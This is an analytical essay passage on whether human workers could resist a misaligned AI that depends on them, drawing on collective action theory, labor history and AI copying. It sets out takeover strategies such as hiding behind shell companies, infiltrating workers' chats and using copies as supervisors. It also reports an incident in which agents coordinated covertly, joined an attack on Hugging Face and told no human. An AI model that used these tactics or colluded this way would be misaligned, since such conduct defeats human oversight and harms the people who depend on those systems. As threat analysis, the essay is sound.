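But an AI may not need to persuade its workers of much. Suppose a newspaper reports that a misaligned AI controls a power company. The operators already work there and need their wages, so if the AI can make them unsure whether the report is true, they will probably go to work as usual. Creating a few weeks of doubt is much closer to what these experiments measured than winning years of loyalty.

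### How long could an AI stay hidden?

Physical work is hard to disguise. A worker replacing cooling pumps in a data center can see what the building is, and its electricity use is too large to hide from grid operators. But most of the work a dependent AI needs also has innocent uses. Data centers serve banks and hospitals, and quartz miners have never known whose chips their quartz will end up in. The AI could tell these workers the truth about their tasks and leave out only who benefits. The work would begin to look strange if no ordinary business would want it, for instance if a company kept building data centers that had no customers.

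The managers of Oak Ridge had a harder secret to keep, since they were hiding the purpose of entire factories. They kept it for about two years with the help of wartime censorship, security officers and workers who trusted the government, but Soviet spies still got into the project. An AI hiding from the government would lack most of that help.

Workers might find out whom they serve by comparing what they know, but only if one of them has noticed something that doesn't fit. Workers who have heard the same lie can easily reassure each other. In ICCT's data, roughly 90 percent of the people recruited for Russia acted with at least one other person, and friends often recruited each other.

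An AI employer's identity is much harder to keep secret with a large workforce. Suppose each worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of finding out who the employer is and proving it in public, independently of the others. The chance that the secret lasts a year with n workers is 0.999ⁿ. That is 96 percent with 40 workers and about 2 percent with 4,000. With the tens of millions of people that Cotra thinks AI needs today, it is practically zero. The AI could improve these odds by hiding behind many separate companies, so that proof about one would not expose the rest.

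Proof may also take a long time. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in its latest update, 29 dated from before the second half of 2025. Researchers could not include them earlier, mostly because investigations were still under way or the link to Russia was uncertain. Publicity hasn't stopped the recruitment. *Disposable* (Pfahler and Weigandt, 2026) reported in November that the Kremlin was still recruiting civilians for sabotage across Europe, after more than four years of arrests and news coverage. New recruits may not have seen the news, or may not connect it with their own job.

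Exposure would do more damage to an AI that depends on permanent staff. Russia can lose a recruit after one job and find another, but a power station can't replace its operators as easily. If the same AI secretly ran a mine in Chile and a chip plant in Taiwan, proof found at the mine would also give the engineers in Taiwan a reason to leave. Some might stay anyway, as Pugachev's Cossacks did, and others might want to leave but wait to see whether their colleagues would too.

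## Do the workers need to act together?

A worker who walks out alone loses her wages and usually changes nothing, so she has good reason to wait for the others, and if everyone waits, nobody leaves. This is a collective action problem, where everyone gains if enough people act, but each person does better by letting others act.

In *collective action*, the economist Mancur Olson (2008) summarizes a theory he first published in 1965. When a strike wins higher wages, every worker in the trade gets them, including those who stayed at work. One worker's decision also rarely determines whether a large strike succeeds. A worker who cares only about her own income will therefore leave the striking to others, however much she wants the strike to succeed. Consumers have the same problem: nearly all of them would gain from lower prices, but no major country has most of its consumers in an organization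 that works mainly for them.

Suppose a successful walkout at a company would be worth $5,000 to each worker, joining it costs $500 in lost pay, and the chance of success equals the share of workers who join. If the company has five workers, each one who joins raises the chance by 20 percentage points. That is worth $1,000 to her, so she joins. If it has 1,000 workers, each one who joins raises the chance by only 0.1 percentage points. That is worth $5 to her, so she stays at work, even though each worker would be $4,500 better off if all 1,000 joined than if none did.

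Besides small numbers, Olson's other solution to the problem is "selective incentives", meaning rewards or punishments that depend on whether a person has done her share. A union may require membership for a job, and a picket line forces strikebreakers to walk past their angry colleagues. An AI could use the same method against a strike by paying a bonus to everyone who stayed at work.

Skilled people usually organize first. Doctors and lawyers organized before manual workers, and craftsmen before laborers. Adam Smith noticed in 1776 that townspeople could easily combine to raise their prices, while country people lived too far apart to do the same. By the same reasoning, the engineers at a chip plant should find it easier to organize than people in different cities who run errands for an AI through a website.

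Someone with an especially large stake may also pay for something that benefits everyone. A government that feared an AI could pay strikers' wages out of taxes, as long as the AI did not control that government.

Large groups act together more often than the theory predicts. In experiments where people can put money into a common pot that benefits the whole group, they put in roughly half their money at first, although each would earn more by giving nothing. They give less in later rounds, as they see others holding back. On October 24, 1975, about 90 percent of Iceland's women refused to do their jobs or their housework, to show how much the country needed them. They all knew the date and had to strike for only a day. The organizers called it a "day off", which made it harder for employers to fire anyone. A data center with backup generators could probably keep running through a one-day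 strike at the power station, so workers who wanted to stop an AI would have to give up much more than a day's pay.

### How one person can stop a walkout

Some people will walk out first, and others will follow only when it looks safe. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others she wants to see act first. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, which makes two rioters, enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

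If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

He lists strikes among the cases that fit the model. Teachers without tenure should have higher thresholds than teachers with it, because schools can dismiss them more easily. An AI that knew its workers' thresholds might be able to prevent a walkout by moving one woman to another site, without buying the loyalty of the whole staff.

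But the workers could undo that by talking. In the second crowd, two people will each riot only if two others do. If they agree beforehand to go together, each will see two others rioting, the first rioter and their partner. That makes three rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 3, and everyone else follows.

People are also less exact than the model assumes. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, added some randomness, so that a person sometimes acts a little before her threshold or a little after it. The probability that she takes part in any round is

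1 ÷ (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is her threshold, L is the percentage of people already taking part, and m is how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With m at 0.2, one of the values they used, a person with threshold 2 who sees one rioter will join about 45 percent of the time. A missing person therefore no longer stops everything.

This small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability in Granovetter's model, and the effect was stronger in larger groups. It also helped groups in which nobody was willing to go first. Without randomness, 100 people who would each join after seeing one other person act would wait forever. These results come from computer simulations, and nobody has measured the thresholds of power station operators. But the results suggest that an AI could not count on preventing a walkout by removing one person, especially from a large workforce.

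### Discontent that nobody shows

An AI would also struggle to learn its workers' thresholds, because people hide their opinions when it is risky to express them. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) used this in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest.

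In Kuran's model, a person decides which side to support in public based on how others will reward or punish her and how much she dislikes pretending. The rewards and punishments depend on how many people already support each side. She ignores the benefits of a new government, since she can't bring one about by herself. While the opposition looks weak, people who hate the government keep quiet. If a small event makes the opposition look a little stronger, those who most dislike pretending change sides, which makes it safer for others to follow. *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran's article on the revolutions of 1989, argues that East Europeans misled everyone, including themselves, by hiding their dislike of their governments.

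This partly answers Olson, because a person can have her own reasons to join a revolt even if she knows her support won't affect the result. It also means that an AI couldn't rely on a staff survey, because workers who feared for their jobs would say they were happy.

However, a workforce that hides its anger looks the same as a contented one. Iran is a famous example because its calm turned out to be false, but many calm workplaces stay calm. People who earn good money from an AI and like their work may have no anger to hide.

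### A few people at a chokepoint

A small group can avoid most of these difficulties if it can stop the work on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that some members of a large group may gain enough from acting to do so without the others, even though the others benefit for free.

In the 1950s the sociologist Michel Crozier found such a group in the French state's tobacco factories. Rules governed almost everything there, and workers got their posts by seniority. According to Sociopedia's *Crozier, Michel*, the maintenance workers had more power than any other workers because machine failure was the only part of production that nobody could control. Each workshop had about a dozen of them. They knew how to repair the machines, and they kept others from learning by giving the operators no explanations and getting rid of the plants' drawings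 and repair instructions. Their supervisors knew too little to check their work, and the operators had to stay on good terms with them to get broken machines fixed.

The maintenance workers used their power to protect their independence and status, and didn't try to take over the factories. Their power depended on keeping their knowledge secret. An AI that recorded every repair would reduce that power, as would sensors that warned of breakdowns.

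AcaWiki's *The bureaucratic phenomenon* quotes Crozier's complaint that earlier theorists treated workers only as hands. He replied that a worker also has a head, which leaves him "free to play his own game". Someone who follows an AI's instructions through an earpiece comes closer to being just a pair of hands. She can still refuse, but she has no secret knowledge that would make her refusal a serious problem for the AI.

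Timothy Mitchell's *Carbon Democracy* (2011) traces coal miners' power to a different source, their control over the flow of a fuel that had no ready substitute. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, industrial countries ran on coal, and most of it traveled along a few railway lines and through a few ports. The miners also worked underground in small groups, mostly out of their managers' sight. Together with railwaymen and dockers, they could cut off a country's energy, and Mitchell argues that they used this threat to win democratic rights and social insurance. He thinks oil weakened workers because it needed fewer of them, kept them above ground where managers could watch them, and moved through pipelines and tankers that companies could often reroute around a strike.

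A dozen mechanics could stop a workshop, but stopping the country by withholding coal took far more miners. Britain had about a million of them, so they first had to solve a collective action problem. It helped that they lived in the same villages, belonged to the same unions and relied on one another for safety underground.

In 1912 nearly a million British miners went on strike, and Parliament passed a minimum wage law for them within weeks. In 1926 about as many refused a pay cut and stayed out for around seven months, but they lost. The government had spent the previous nine months preparing, coal merchants had built up stocks, and ships brought in more from abroad. Most of the miners went back to longer hours and lower pay. A data center's backup generators have fuel for only hours or days, so the workers who supply its power are in a better position than the miners of 1926, at least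 until an AI arranges larger reserves.

### When suppliers compete

Miners in one valley had little power if another valley kept digging. In Mohseni's mathematical version of this point, if any one of several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, each group gets only its fallback payoff (what it gets if bargaining fails), however much the AI needs the input. Fighting or losing resources to the AI could also have made this payoff worse than what people had before the AI existed.

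The proof relies on undercutting. Suppose two repair crews could each keep a data center running for a year, and the AI would lose $50 million if neither did. A crew that doesn't get the contract can earn $1 million from other work. If crew A asks for $20 million, crew B can ask for $19 million and get the whole contract. Crew A would then do better to ask for $18 million. Each has a reason to undercut the other until both ask for $1 million. Neither will go lower, because other work would pay more.

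The table shows how the price changes with the situation.

| Situation | Most that the crews can get |
|---|---|
| The crews compete | $1 million for the one the AI chooses |
| The crews compete, and the AI would lose $5 billion without them | $1 million for the one the AI chooses |
| The crews compete, and crew B's other work pays $3 million | Just under $3 million for crew A |
| The crews bargain as one | $50 million between them |
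| Crew A refuses to work for the AI at any price | $50 million for crew B |

In the second row, the AI needs the crews a hundred times as much as in the first, but the crews gain nothing from this. If the two crews formed a coalition, they could share up to $50 million, and Mohseni allows for this exception.

In the last row, crew A refuses on principle, so crew B has no competitor and can charge up to $50 million. The more people join a boycott, the more the others can earn by breaking it, and when almost everyone joins, the few who break it get rich.

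Olson would expect two large suppliers to behave differently. Each would notice what the other did, so they would have reason to bargain until they reached the price best for both, provided new competitors couldn't easily enter. The suppliers in Mohseni's proof name their price only once. Two companies bidding for the same contract every year might learn to keep the price high, but 10,000 electricians could hardly do so without a union.

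The result also assumes that one crew can do all the work. If the data center needs both crews, neither can replace the other, and each can hold out for more. This is another reason the number of workers an AI needs matters. If Lee is right that it needs tens of millions of people in particular places, it will sometimes have no spare crew nearby.

### Why would a well-paid worker refuse?

Mohseni's crews want money, which a worker might give up by refusing to serve a misaligned AI. Unlike her, most slaves and serfs who resisted were trying to end something that was already hurting them, though resisting was very dangerous. A slave who escaped was free of his master even if nobody else ran away. The English peasants who rebelled in 1381 objected to a poll tax they had to pay themselves, and many wanted an end to their own serfdom.

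The AI's employee may have a pleasant job and a high salary. Her main reason to quit would be to prevent a harm that would fall on everyone. If others prevented it, she would be just as safe and could keep her salary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses air pollution as an example of this kind of problem. One driver's exhaust makes no noticeable difference to the air she breathes, so she has little selfish reason to drive less.

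Suppose she believes quitting would reduce the chance of an AI killing everyone by one in a million. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth about $10. If she counts only her own life, she would give up a salary of, say, $200,000 for a benefit worth $10. Counting a husband and two children as well raises the benefit to $40.

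But the same decision would save 8,000 of the world's eight billion people on average. At $10 million each, that is worth $80 billion, so she should quit even if she cares only 1/400,000 as much about a stranger as about herself. Olson's argument applies to self-interested people, and few people are that selfish. The weak point in this calculation is the one-in-a-million figure, because her quitting might make no difference if someone else would take over her shift the next morning.

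Fear for her family doesn't change this calculation much, because quitting would protect her children no more than anyone else's. Fear would be a stronger motive if quitting took her out of danger. For instance, if a government threatened to bomb the data center, everyone who worked there would have a personal reason to stay home.

Professional duty has led some well-paid workers to protest. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the US military analyze drone footage. About a dozen resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. The employees were objecting to harm to others, and nearly all of them kept their jobs. In 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests over a cloud computing contract with Israel, and kept the contract. A licensed operator has a more selfish reason to follow her profession's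 rules, since she could lose her license and be unable to work anywhere.

The law can give each worker a reason to stop, whatever the others do. In October 2022 the US government barred Americans without a license from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Within days the Dutch machine maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The engineers didn't have to organize, agree about the policy or wait for their colleagues, because each risked punishment by carrying on, which is what Olson called a selective incentive. Such a law would work against an AI only if a government outside the AI's command recognized the danger and could still enforce its laws.

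### Protests by workers whom software manages

Millions of drivers and couriers already work under apps that assign their jobs, set their pay and can close their accounts. Some researchers predicted that such workers would never manage to organize, since they work alone and mostly count as self-employed.

In *A global analysis of worker protest in digital labour platforms*, a study for the International Labour Organization, Bessa, Joyce and colleagues (2022) searched news reports for protests by ride-hailing drivers and couriers and found 1,271 in 57 countries between January 2017 and July 2020. In 48 percent of these, workers acted in informal groups without a union or any other organization. About a third were against more than one company, which is encouraging for workers who might face an AI that hid behind several firms.

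Most of the protests were small. Where reports gave the size, the most common range was 11 to 49 people, although 65 protests had more than 1,000. They usually lasted less than a day. Pay was an issue in 64 percent of them, and complaints about how the algorithms worked were far less common. The count of protests is probably too low, because newspapers miss many small ones.

Fear clearly affected what the workers protested about. Health and safety was an issue in 11 percent of protests before 2020 and in 65 percent in the second quarter of 2020, as COVID-19 spread. But a courier without a mask was in immediate danger and could ask the company for a mask. Fear of what an AI might do to humankind in five years is less likely to lead people to protest.

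*Resilience through resistance*, by the ILO researchers Williams and Rani (2026), gives newer figures. The same database had recorded 1,938 protests by the end of 2022, but ILO surveys show that few workers took part. In those surveys, 8.9 percent of taxi drivers and 3.4 percent of delivery workers had ever joined a protest or a collective log-off, in which drivers switch off the app together. Among the taxi drivers, the share ranged from a third in Morocco to none in Uganda. About two-thirds of those who took part said they had not yet achieved their aims.

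Given Mohseni's result, we would expect a low success rate, since one driver can easily replace another. Williams and Rani also mention the threat of punishment. About 19 percent of the taxi drivers and 15 percent of the delivery workers had an account closed at some point, though not necessarily for protesting.

These protests show that workers can organize against software. They are weaker evidence that workers would refuse to serve it, since most of the protesters wanted better pay from the same company and went back to work the next day. A power station's operators are harder to replace than couriers and see each other every shift, so they should find it easier to organize and to win.

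### Can an AI hear what its workers are planning?

Workers need to communicate, and they can do it almost for free. In the ILO surveys, 28 percent of taxi drivers and 33 percent of delivery workers belonged to work-related groups on WhatsApp, Facebook or similar services. About four in five of them exchanged messages several times a week. In India, beauticians who worked through an app shared screenshots of their earnings in different areas to figure out how the algorithm set their pay. A taxi driver in Chile said that when he was in trouble, he sent a code to his group and the others followed him by GPS.

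An AI employer could read everything its staff wrote on the company's systems as they wrote it, and it would hear everything said near a worker with an earpiece. Secret police forces never had enough people to watch a whole country this closely. East Germany's Stasi had about 90,000 full-time employees and perhaps 180,000 informers to watch 16 million people. The AI could also join a WhatsApp group by pretending to be a worker, then spread a rumor that a strike was off or propose one to see who was interested. Encryption wouldn't protect the group, because its members would have let the AI in.

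An EU directive adopted in October 2024 requires companies that manage people through apps to give them a private way to contact each other, and bars the companies from monitoring it. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. The directive protects couriers from ordinary companies, but a misaligned AI might ignore it. It also doesn't cover most power stations, because their staff are not platform workers.

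An AI may learn less from close surveillance than it expects. People who know that their employer reads their messages will write what it wants to read, as Kuran described. They may also coordinate without messages. In the autumn of 1989, people in Leipzig knew that others would gather after the Monday prayers at St. Nicholas Church, so nobody had to send invitations. The Stasi also knew the time and place, but on October 9 about 70,000 people marched and the police let them pass.

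Surveillance prevents a walkout only if the watcher has some way to stop the people it catches. East Germany could imprison them. An AI running an ordinary company can fire them, but that threat only frightens people who want to keep their jobs, such as a courier who needs the work, and not an engineer who has already decided to leave. The AI would do better to identify the engineer before she decides, and offer her more money or transfer her to a plant where she knows nobody.

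A small group is also much harder to spy on than a large one. A strike by thousands of electricians needs meetings, messages and leaders, which would give an AI many chances to notice it. Five specialists who look after one machine can plan in person at someone's home, with no phones in the room.

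## What changes when the ruler can copy itself?

Rulers have always needed people to direct and watch their workers, and those people could change sides too. Stasi officers, for example, had to find informers, pay them and guess which ones were lying. An AI that wants another informer, clerk or supervisor can start another copy of itself. Copying could free it from relying on most of the people in these roles, but it would still need electricians and others to do physical work.

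### What a copy costs

A trained model is a file of weights. A file of a trillion one-byte weights fits on an ordinary hard drive. The model does nothing until someone loads it onto AI chips. The same loaded weights can then be used for many tasks at once, and engineers call each running task an instance. When people talk about a million copies of an AI, they usually mean a million instances.

Instances of one model have the same skills, but each keeps its own record of its instructions and of what has happened so far. If one instance detects that a mechanic is planning to quit, the others won't have that information unless it sends it to them.

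Suppose a server with eight AI chips costs $300,000, lasts six years, draws 10 kilowatts including cooling, and runs 50 instances at once. Each instance then uses $1,000 worth of hardware a year and 200 watts of power, which costs about $140 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The number of instances per server depends heavily on model size and task length, so the true cost could easily be ten times higher or lower.

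An early blog essay, Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, explains that there could be so many copies because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Using Cotra's estimates, the essay calculated that whoever trained the first AI able to do any remote job could use the same chips to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That number equals 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies by 2030, if each needed no more computing than a human brain.

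At 200 watts each, 300 million instances would use 60 gigawatts, or about an eighth of the electricity that the United States uses on average. People would have to build and run the power stations, because the instances couldn't do physical work themselves. Cold Takes accepts that AIs without bodies would have to recruit human allies or operate robots remotely. Copying the AI doesn't produce more people to do physical work, and each new server adds to the maintenance they have to do. An AI that can't get more chips can add supervisors only by taking instances away from other work.

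### The people between a ruler and the workers

Planters in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, ran their sugar estates through drivers, enslaved men who set the pace of work and whipped those who fell behind. On August 14, 1791, about 200 delegates from plantations across the north of the colony, most of them drivers, met to plan a revolt, which began eight days later. The drivers already knew how to direct large groups of workers, and the workers were used to following them.

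Losing guards can be even more dangerous. In Petrograd on March 11, 1917, a unit of the Volynsky regiment obeyed an order to fire on demonstrators. The next morning its men refused to go out again and killed their commander. Other regiments joined the mutiny within hours, and Tsar Nicholas II abdicated three days later.

Forethought argues that a ruler's dependence on other people spreads power through a society. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and has to keep enough of them on his side. AI systems could do these jobs and be loyal to one person. A leader could then stage a coup without persuading anyone to join it, use AI to replace people who went on strike against it, and later replace the allies who had helped him.

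The leader in this argument is usually human, such as a president, a general or the head of an AI company. Forethought adds that the leader's AI systems might be secretly misaligned and could let his coup succeed, then take power from him. But Forethought assumes robots that fully replace soldiers and laborers. A dependent AI lacks such robots, so it couldn't replace soldiers like those of the Volynsky regiment, though it could take over at least the order-giving and surveillance done by the drivers of Saint-Domingue.

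An AI that replaced its human supervisors with copies of itself would also have nobody to fill in for striking workers. When air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, their supervisors did some of their work.

### One supervisor for every worker

Suppose a company has 1,000 workers on an eight-hour shift. It can hire one overseer for every 25 workers, at $80,000 a year each, or run one AI instance per worker at the cost estimated above. Each human overseer has a 5 percent chance of siding with the workers in a strike, independently of the others. The AI has a 5 percent chance of a fault that makes it useless as a supervisor, and every instance would share it.

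| | 40 human overseers | 1,000 AI instances |
|---|---|---|
| Attention per worker per shift | 19 minutes | 8 hours |
| Cost per year | $3.2 million | $1.14 million |
| Chance that at least one supervisor fails | 87 percent | 5 percent |
| Chance that all of them fail | Practically zero | 5 percent |

With 1,000 instances in place of 40 human overseers, the AI gives each worker 25 times as much attention for about a third of the price. The workers can probably find one human overseer who will ignore rule-breaking, but they have almost no chance of persuading all 40. A trick that fools one instance of the AI, however, would probably fool the other 999 too. A worker who discovered such a trick could teach it to everyone, and it would work until the AI found out and corrected the fault in every instance at once.

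How useful this attention is depends on the job. In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (2009, first published in 1984), the economist Fenoaltea distinguishes work that mainly takes effort from work that mainly takes care. An overseer can see from a distance whether a gang is digging, so one man with a whip could drive many slaves. He can't easily see whether a craftsman is working well, and a frightened or resentful craftsman can do damage that nobody notices until later. Masters therefore had reason to reward careful work, including with the chance of freedom.

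Fenoaltea uses this to explain how masters treated slaves in mines, farms, workshops and households, in antiquity and in the Americas. There were exceptions, such as Roman vineyards. The Roman writer Columella reported that chained slaves worked most of them, although pruning vines takes skill. He explained that the work needed quick minds, which troublemakers tended to have.

The workers with the most leverage over an AI, such as chip engineers and turbine mechanics, do careful work. A copy of the AI that watched a mechanic through a camera all day could tell whether she was busy, but not necessarily whether she had done the repair well. Making more copies to supervise workers would therefore help the AI least with the people who are hardest to replace, unless instruments could check their work.

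An AI without state backing can't whip anyone, so it has to choose between bonuses and penalties such as fines or dismissal. Fenoaltea applies the same reasoning to industrial contracts for free workers. An AI would probably pay its mechanics bonuses for keeping machines running and dock the pay of warehouse workers who slow down.

Workers can also use close supervision against their supervisor. In a work-to-rule, they follow every instruction exactly and do nothing else. This can slow a workplace badly because written instructions never cover everything, yet an instance watching such a worker would see perfect obedience.

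### The ruler's death

A human ruler has one body, and subordinates have often gained the most when it failed. Sultan Suleiman died on campaign in Hungary in September 1566, and his grand vizier hid the death for about seven weeks while Suleiman's son Selim came to take over. The Janissaries, the sultan's slave infantry, still blocked Selim's procession into Istanbul until he promised them the bonus they expected from a new ruler. The Mamluks gained far more from a sultan's death in 1250.

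If someone shuts down one instance of an AI, another can continue its work. There is no child heir for officials to control and no new ruler who has to buy the army's support. An AI also doesn't age, so it can be patient. To end its rule, people would have to destroy every copy of its model file or keep all the copies away from chips that can run them.

An AI's files are easier to hide than the chips that run them. Cold Takes notes that people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers if it became obvious that the AIs were hostile. It predicts that the AIs would prepare by having human allies buy property and servers in their own names. The staff of a data center are in the best position to shut it down, so copying may make them more important to an AI's survival than a palace guard was to a sultan's.

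Copying doesn't help when an AI needs a better successor to keep up with its rivals, since a model with different weights might have different goals.

### Copies that fail together

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The computers failed together because they all ran the same software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after little more than an hour, but many of the machines could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand, one at a time. Airlines canceled thousands of flights.

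Copies of an AI share weights and often data centers, so they have the same weakness. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) asks whether this could make AI systems treat people well. It starts from the novelist Samuel Butler's 1863 guess that machines would be kind to people because their existence would depend on ours.

In the model, some copies in a family of AI systems use part of their resources to help people, and the rest use everything to make more copies. The helpful copies multiply more slowly in a normal training cycle. Occasionally a failure hits the whole family, and people choose which copies to restore. If they restore only the helpful ones, a family of 1,000 copies with 200 helpful ones keeps those 200, while a family with no helpful copies is wiped out. A family with some helpful copies therefore grows faster in the long run, even if no copy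 plans this or cares about anyone.

When people offer restoration but no other reward, the share of helpful copies that gives the fastest long-run growth is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle, c is the fraction of a copy's resources that helping costs, and s is how accurately people target the helpful copies when they restore (0.5 means that they make no distinction). The last quantity, a, is the AI's ability to repair itself as a fraction of people's ability to repair it. The table gives results for a 2 percent chance of failure and a 10 percent cost of helping, an example that Lo and Zhao use themselves.

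| Accuracy of targeting | AI's self-repair relative to people's | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 | 20 percent |
| 95 percent | 0 | 15 percent |
| 90 percent | 0 | 8 percent |
| 85 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 100 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 100 percent | 21 percent | 0 |

Butler's guess therefore holds only if people target their help accurately and the AI continues to depend on it. In the fourth row, the AI depends on people completely but has no reason to help them, because they restore too many of the unhelpful copies. In the last row, people make no mistakes, but the AI can do about a fifth as much to repair itself as they can, which is enough to make helping them a waste.

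An AI can become less dependent on people even if its technology stays the same. Suppose the number of copies grows fivefold while the number of repair crews stays fixed. Each copy can then expect a fifth as much human help, so self-repair that was worth 5 percent of the human help each copy received is now worth 25 percent, which is past the limit. This applies only to repairs that people do by hand, since a software patch can fix every copy at once.

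An AI could also put resources directly into repairing itself. In the model, it does this only once self-repair protects it more than spending the same resources on helping people would, but it then stops helping altogether. People might see no gradual decline in help to warn them.

Targeting can fade because it takes effort, which creates a collective action problem. Lo and Zhao treat this as natural selection among people over generations. Olson's version of the problem would take effect much sooner. A repair firm that investigates whom a data center really serves will charge more than one that doesn't, and lose the contract.

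People could instead punish systems that they judge to be unhelpful, but harsh punishment can backfire. In one of the paper's examples, where evaluators are wrong 10 percent of the time, helpful systems do best if the punishment cuts a failing system's growth by about 12 to 56 percent. Above that, systems that only pretend to help do better, because the evaluators never catch them but sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake.

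To see how often the insurance would be enough, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of assumptions, all for AI that couldn't repair itself. Only 2.4 percent of them produced a helpful share large enough to sustain the human population as AI became more abundant. The figure rose to 36.4 percent when people also rewarded helpful systems in normal times, at 20 percent of what a copy would otherwise produce. Lo and Zhao warn that these percentages aren't probabilities, since nobody knows the real values. But the comparison suggests that people would do better to reward helpful systems all the time than to wait for a disaster.

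The process is also too slow to protect anyone soon. In simulations of what happens after human controls end, the mix of copies typically took between 600 and 2,200 training cycles to settle near its long-run level. Even with a new cycle every three months, 600 cycles would take 150 years, while Cotra thinks AI will probably stop needing people within ten years. Companies decide which AI models to keep much faster than this. An AI might also see the advantage of helping, or of pretending to help, without waiting for natural selection, which the simulations leave out.

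In the model, an AI that can't repair itself at all can't drive the human population to zero, because a shrinking population can't restore it after failures. This result matters whether or not selection is slow. The people who restart failed machines therefore have more leverage during a shared failure than at any other time. An AI could store spare chips to prepare for a strike by its chip engineers, but planning its own recovery from a fault that had disabled every copy would be much harder.

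### Do copies act as one?

The insurance works because some copies help people while others don't. If all the copies acted together, they would all help or all refuse, and Lo and Zhao find that help would then be harder to sustain. With the table's numbers and perfect targeting, the copies would stop helping once their self-repair reached about 0.6 percent of people's, instead of about 20 percent.

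The best evidence on how copies treat each other comes from a July 2026 incident that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model.

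These agents handled a succession smoothly. The agent that had started the message board was running low on its computing budget when a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget introduced itself. The older agent sent its notes to the newer one, which later gave hundreds of assignments to others.

The result was less orderly than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). In a random sample of 30 agents, only 9 had ever received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents ignored requests to wait, and one complained that another had overwritten shared work. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 published cryptographic keys so others could check which messages were theirs.

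Some agents also took risks for the group by running experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test but might produce information the others could use. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or believed they had already spoiled their results, so most volunteers probably gave up little. One agent with a very large budget also agreed after others pressed it. But the agent that first proposed one of these experiments canceled its own most ambitious version because the risk to its task was too high.

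Shared interest explains much of this cooperation. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, 97 sought information about the program that would score them, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An AI classified the agents' motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. At least one agent decided against joining because the attack was malicious.

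However, none of the roughly 1,200 agents told a human what was happening, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. If each of 1,200 human conspirators had a 1 percent chance of informing, the chance that nobody did would be about 1 in 170,000. This is the most worrying result for workers who hope that someone on the ruler's side will warn them. But a few agents seem to have stayed silent because they thought reporting wasn't their task or saw no way to do it. Giving agents a clear way to report might change that, but the incident didn't test it.

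It also can't show that the agents cooperated because they were copies. About 5 percent were instances of a different OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and they joined in. An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught agents to collaborate in some situations, which could explain the behavior without loyalty to copies. The agents were also all trying to pass the same kind of test. A proper test of loyalty would give copies opposing instructions, such as having one bargain for a company and another for its workers.

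Checking so many agents was hard even for the investigators. They used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis in six days, mainly to study some 1,300 transcripts and the message board. Their AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. The analysts were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analysts had lied. An AI ruler that used copies to check its other copies would have the same difficulty.

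The attack lost most of its strength before Hugging Face locked the agents out. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them. The agents could easily replace one leader, but they could not continue once the machines they shared stopped running them.

If workers planning a strike against an AI ask a chatbot for advice, the chatbot may be an instance of the same model that manages their plant. The workers get an adviser as capable as their manager if copies follow the instructions of whoever is using them, but if copies favor one another, the workers have told an informer their plans. They could use a different company's model, but Cold Takes warns that having many competing AIs won't protect people if the AIs are willing to work together against them.

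## Does time favor the AI or its workers?

Copies of an AI can plan and supervise, but the AI will depend on people until machines can do the physical work. Medieval lords had no such machines to wait for. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349, and the surviving laborers demanded higher wages. Parliament ordered them to work at the old rates, yet many landowners paid more because they needed to bring in the harvest. A lord who held out gained little, since the population stayed low for more than a century. By 1500 serfdom had nearly disappeared from England.

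An AI could give its workers what they ask for this year and expect to need fewer of them next year. This strategy works only if the AI's dependence on them is shrinking. If robots stop improving, the AI will have to go on making concessions, as the lords did, but if robots improve quickly, the workers will have to use their leverage soon or lose it.

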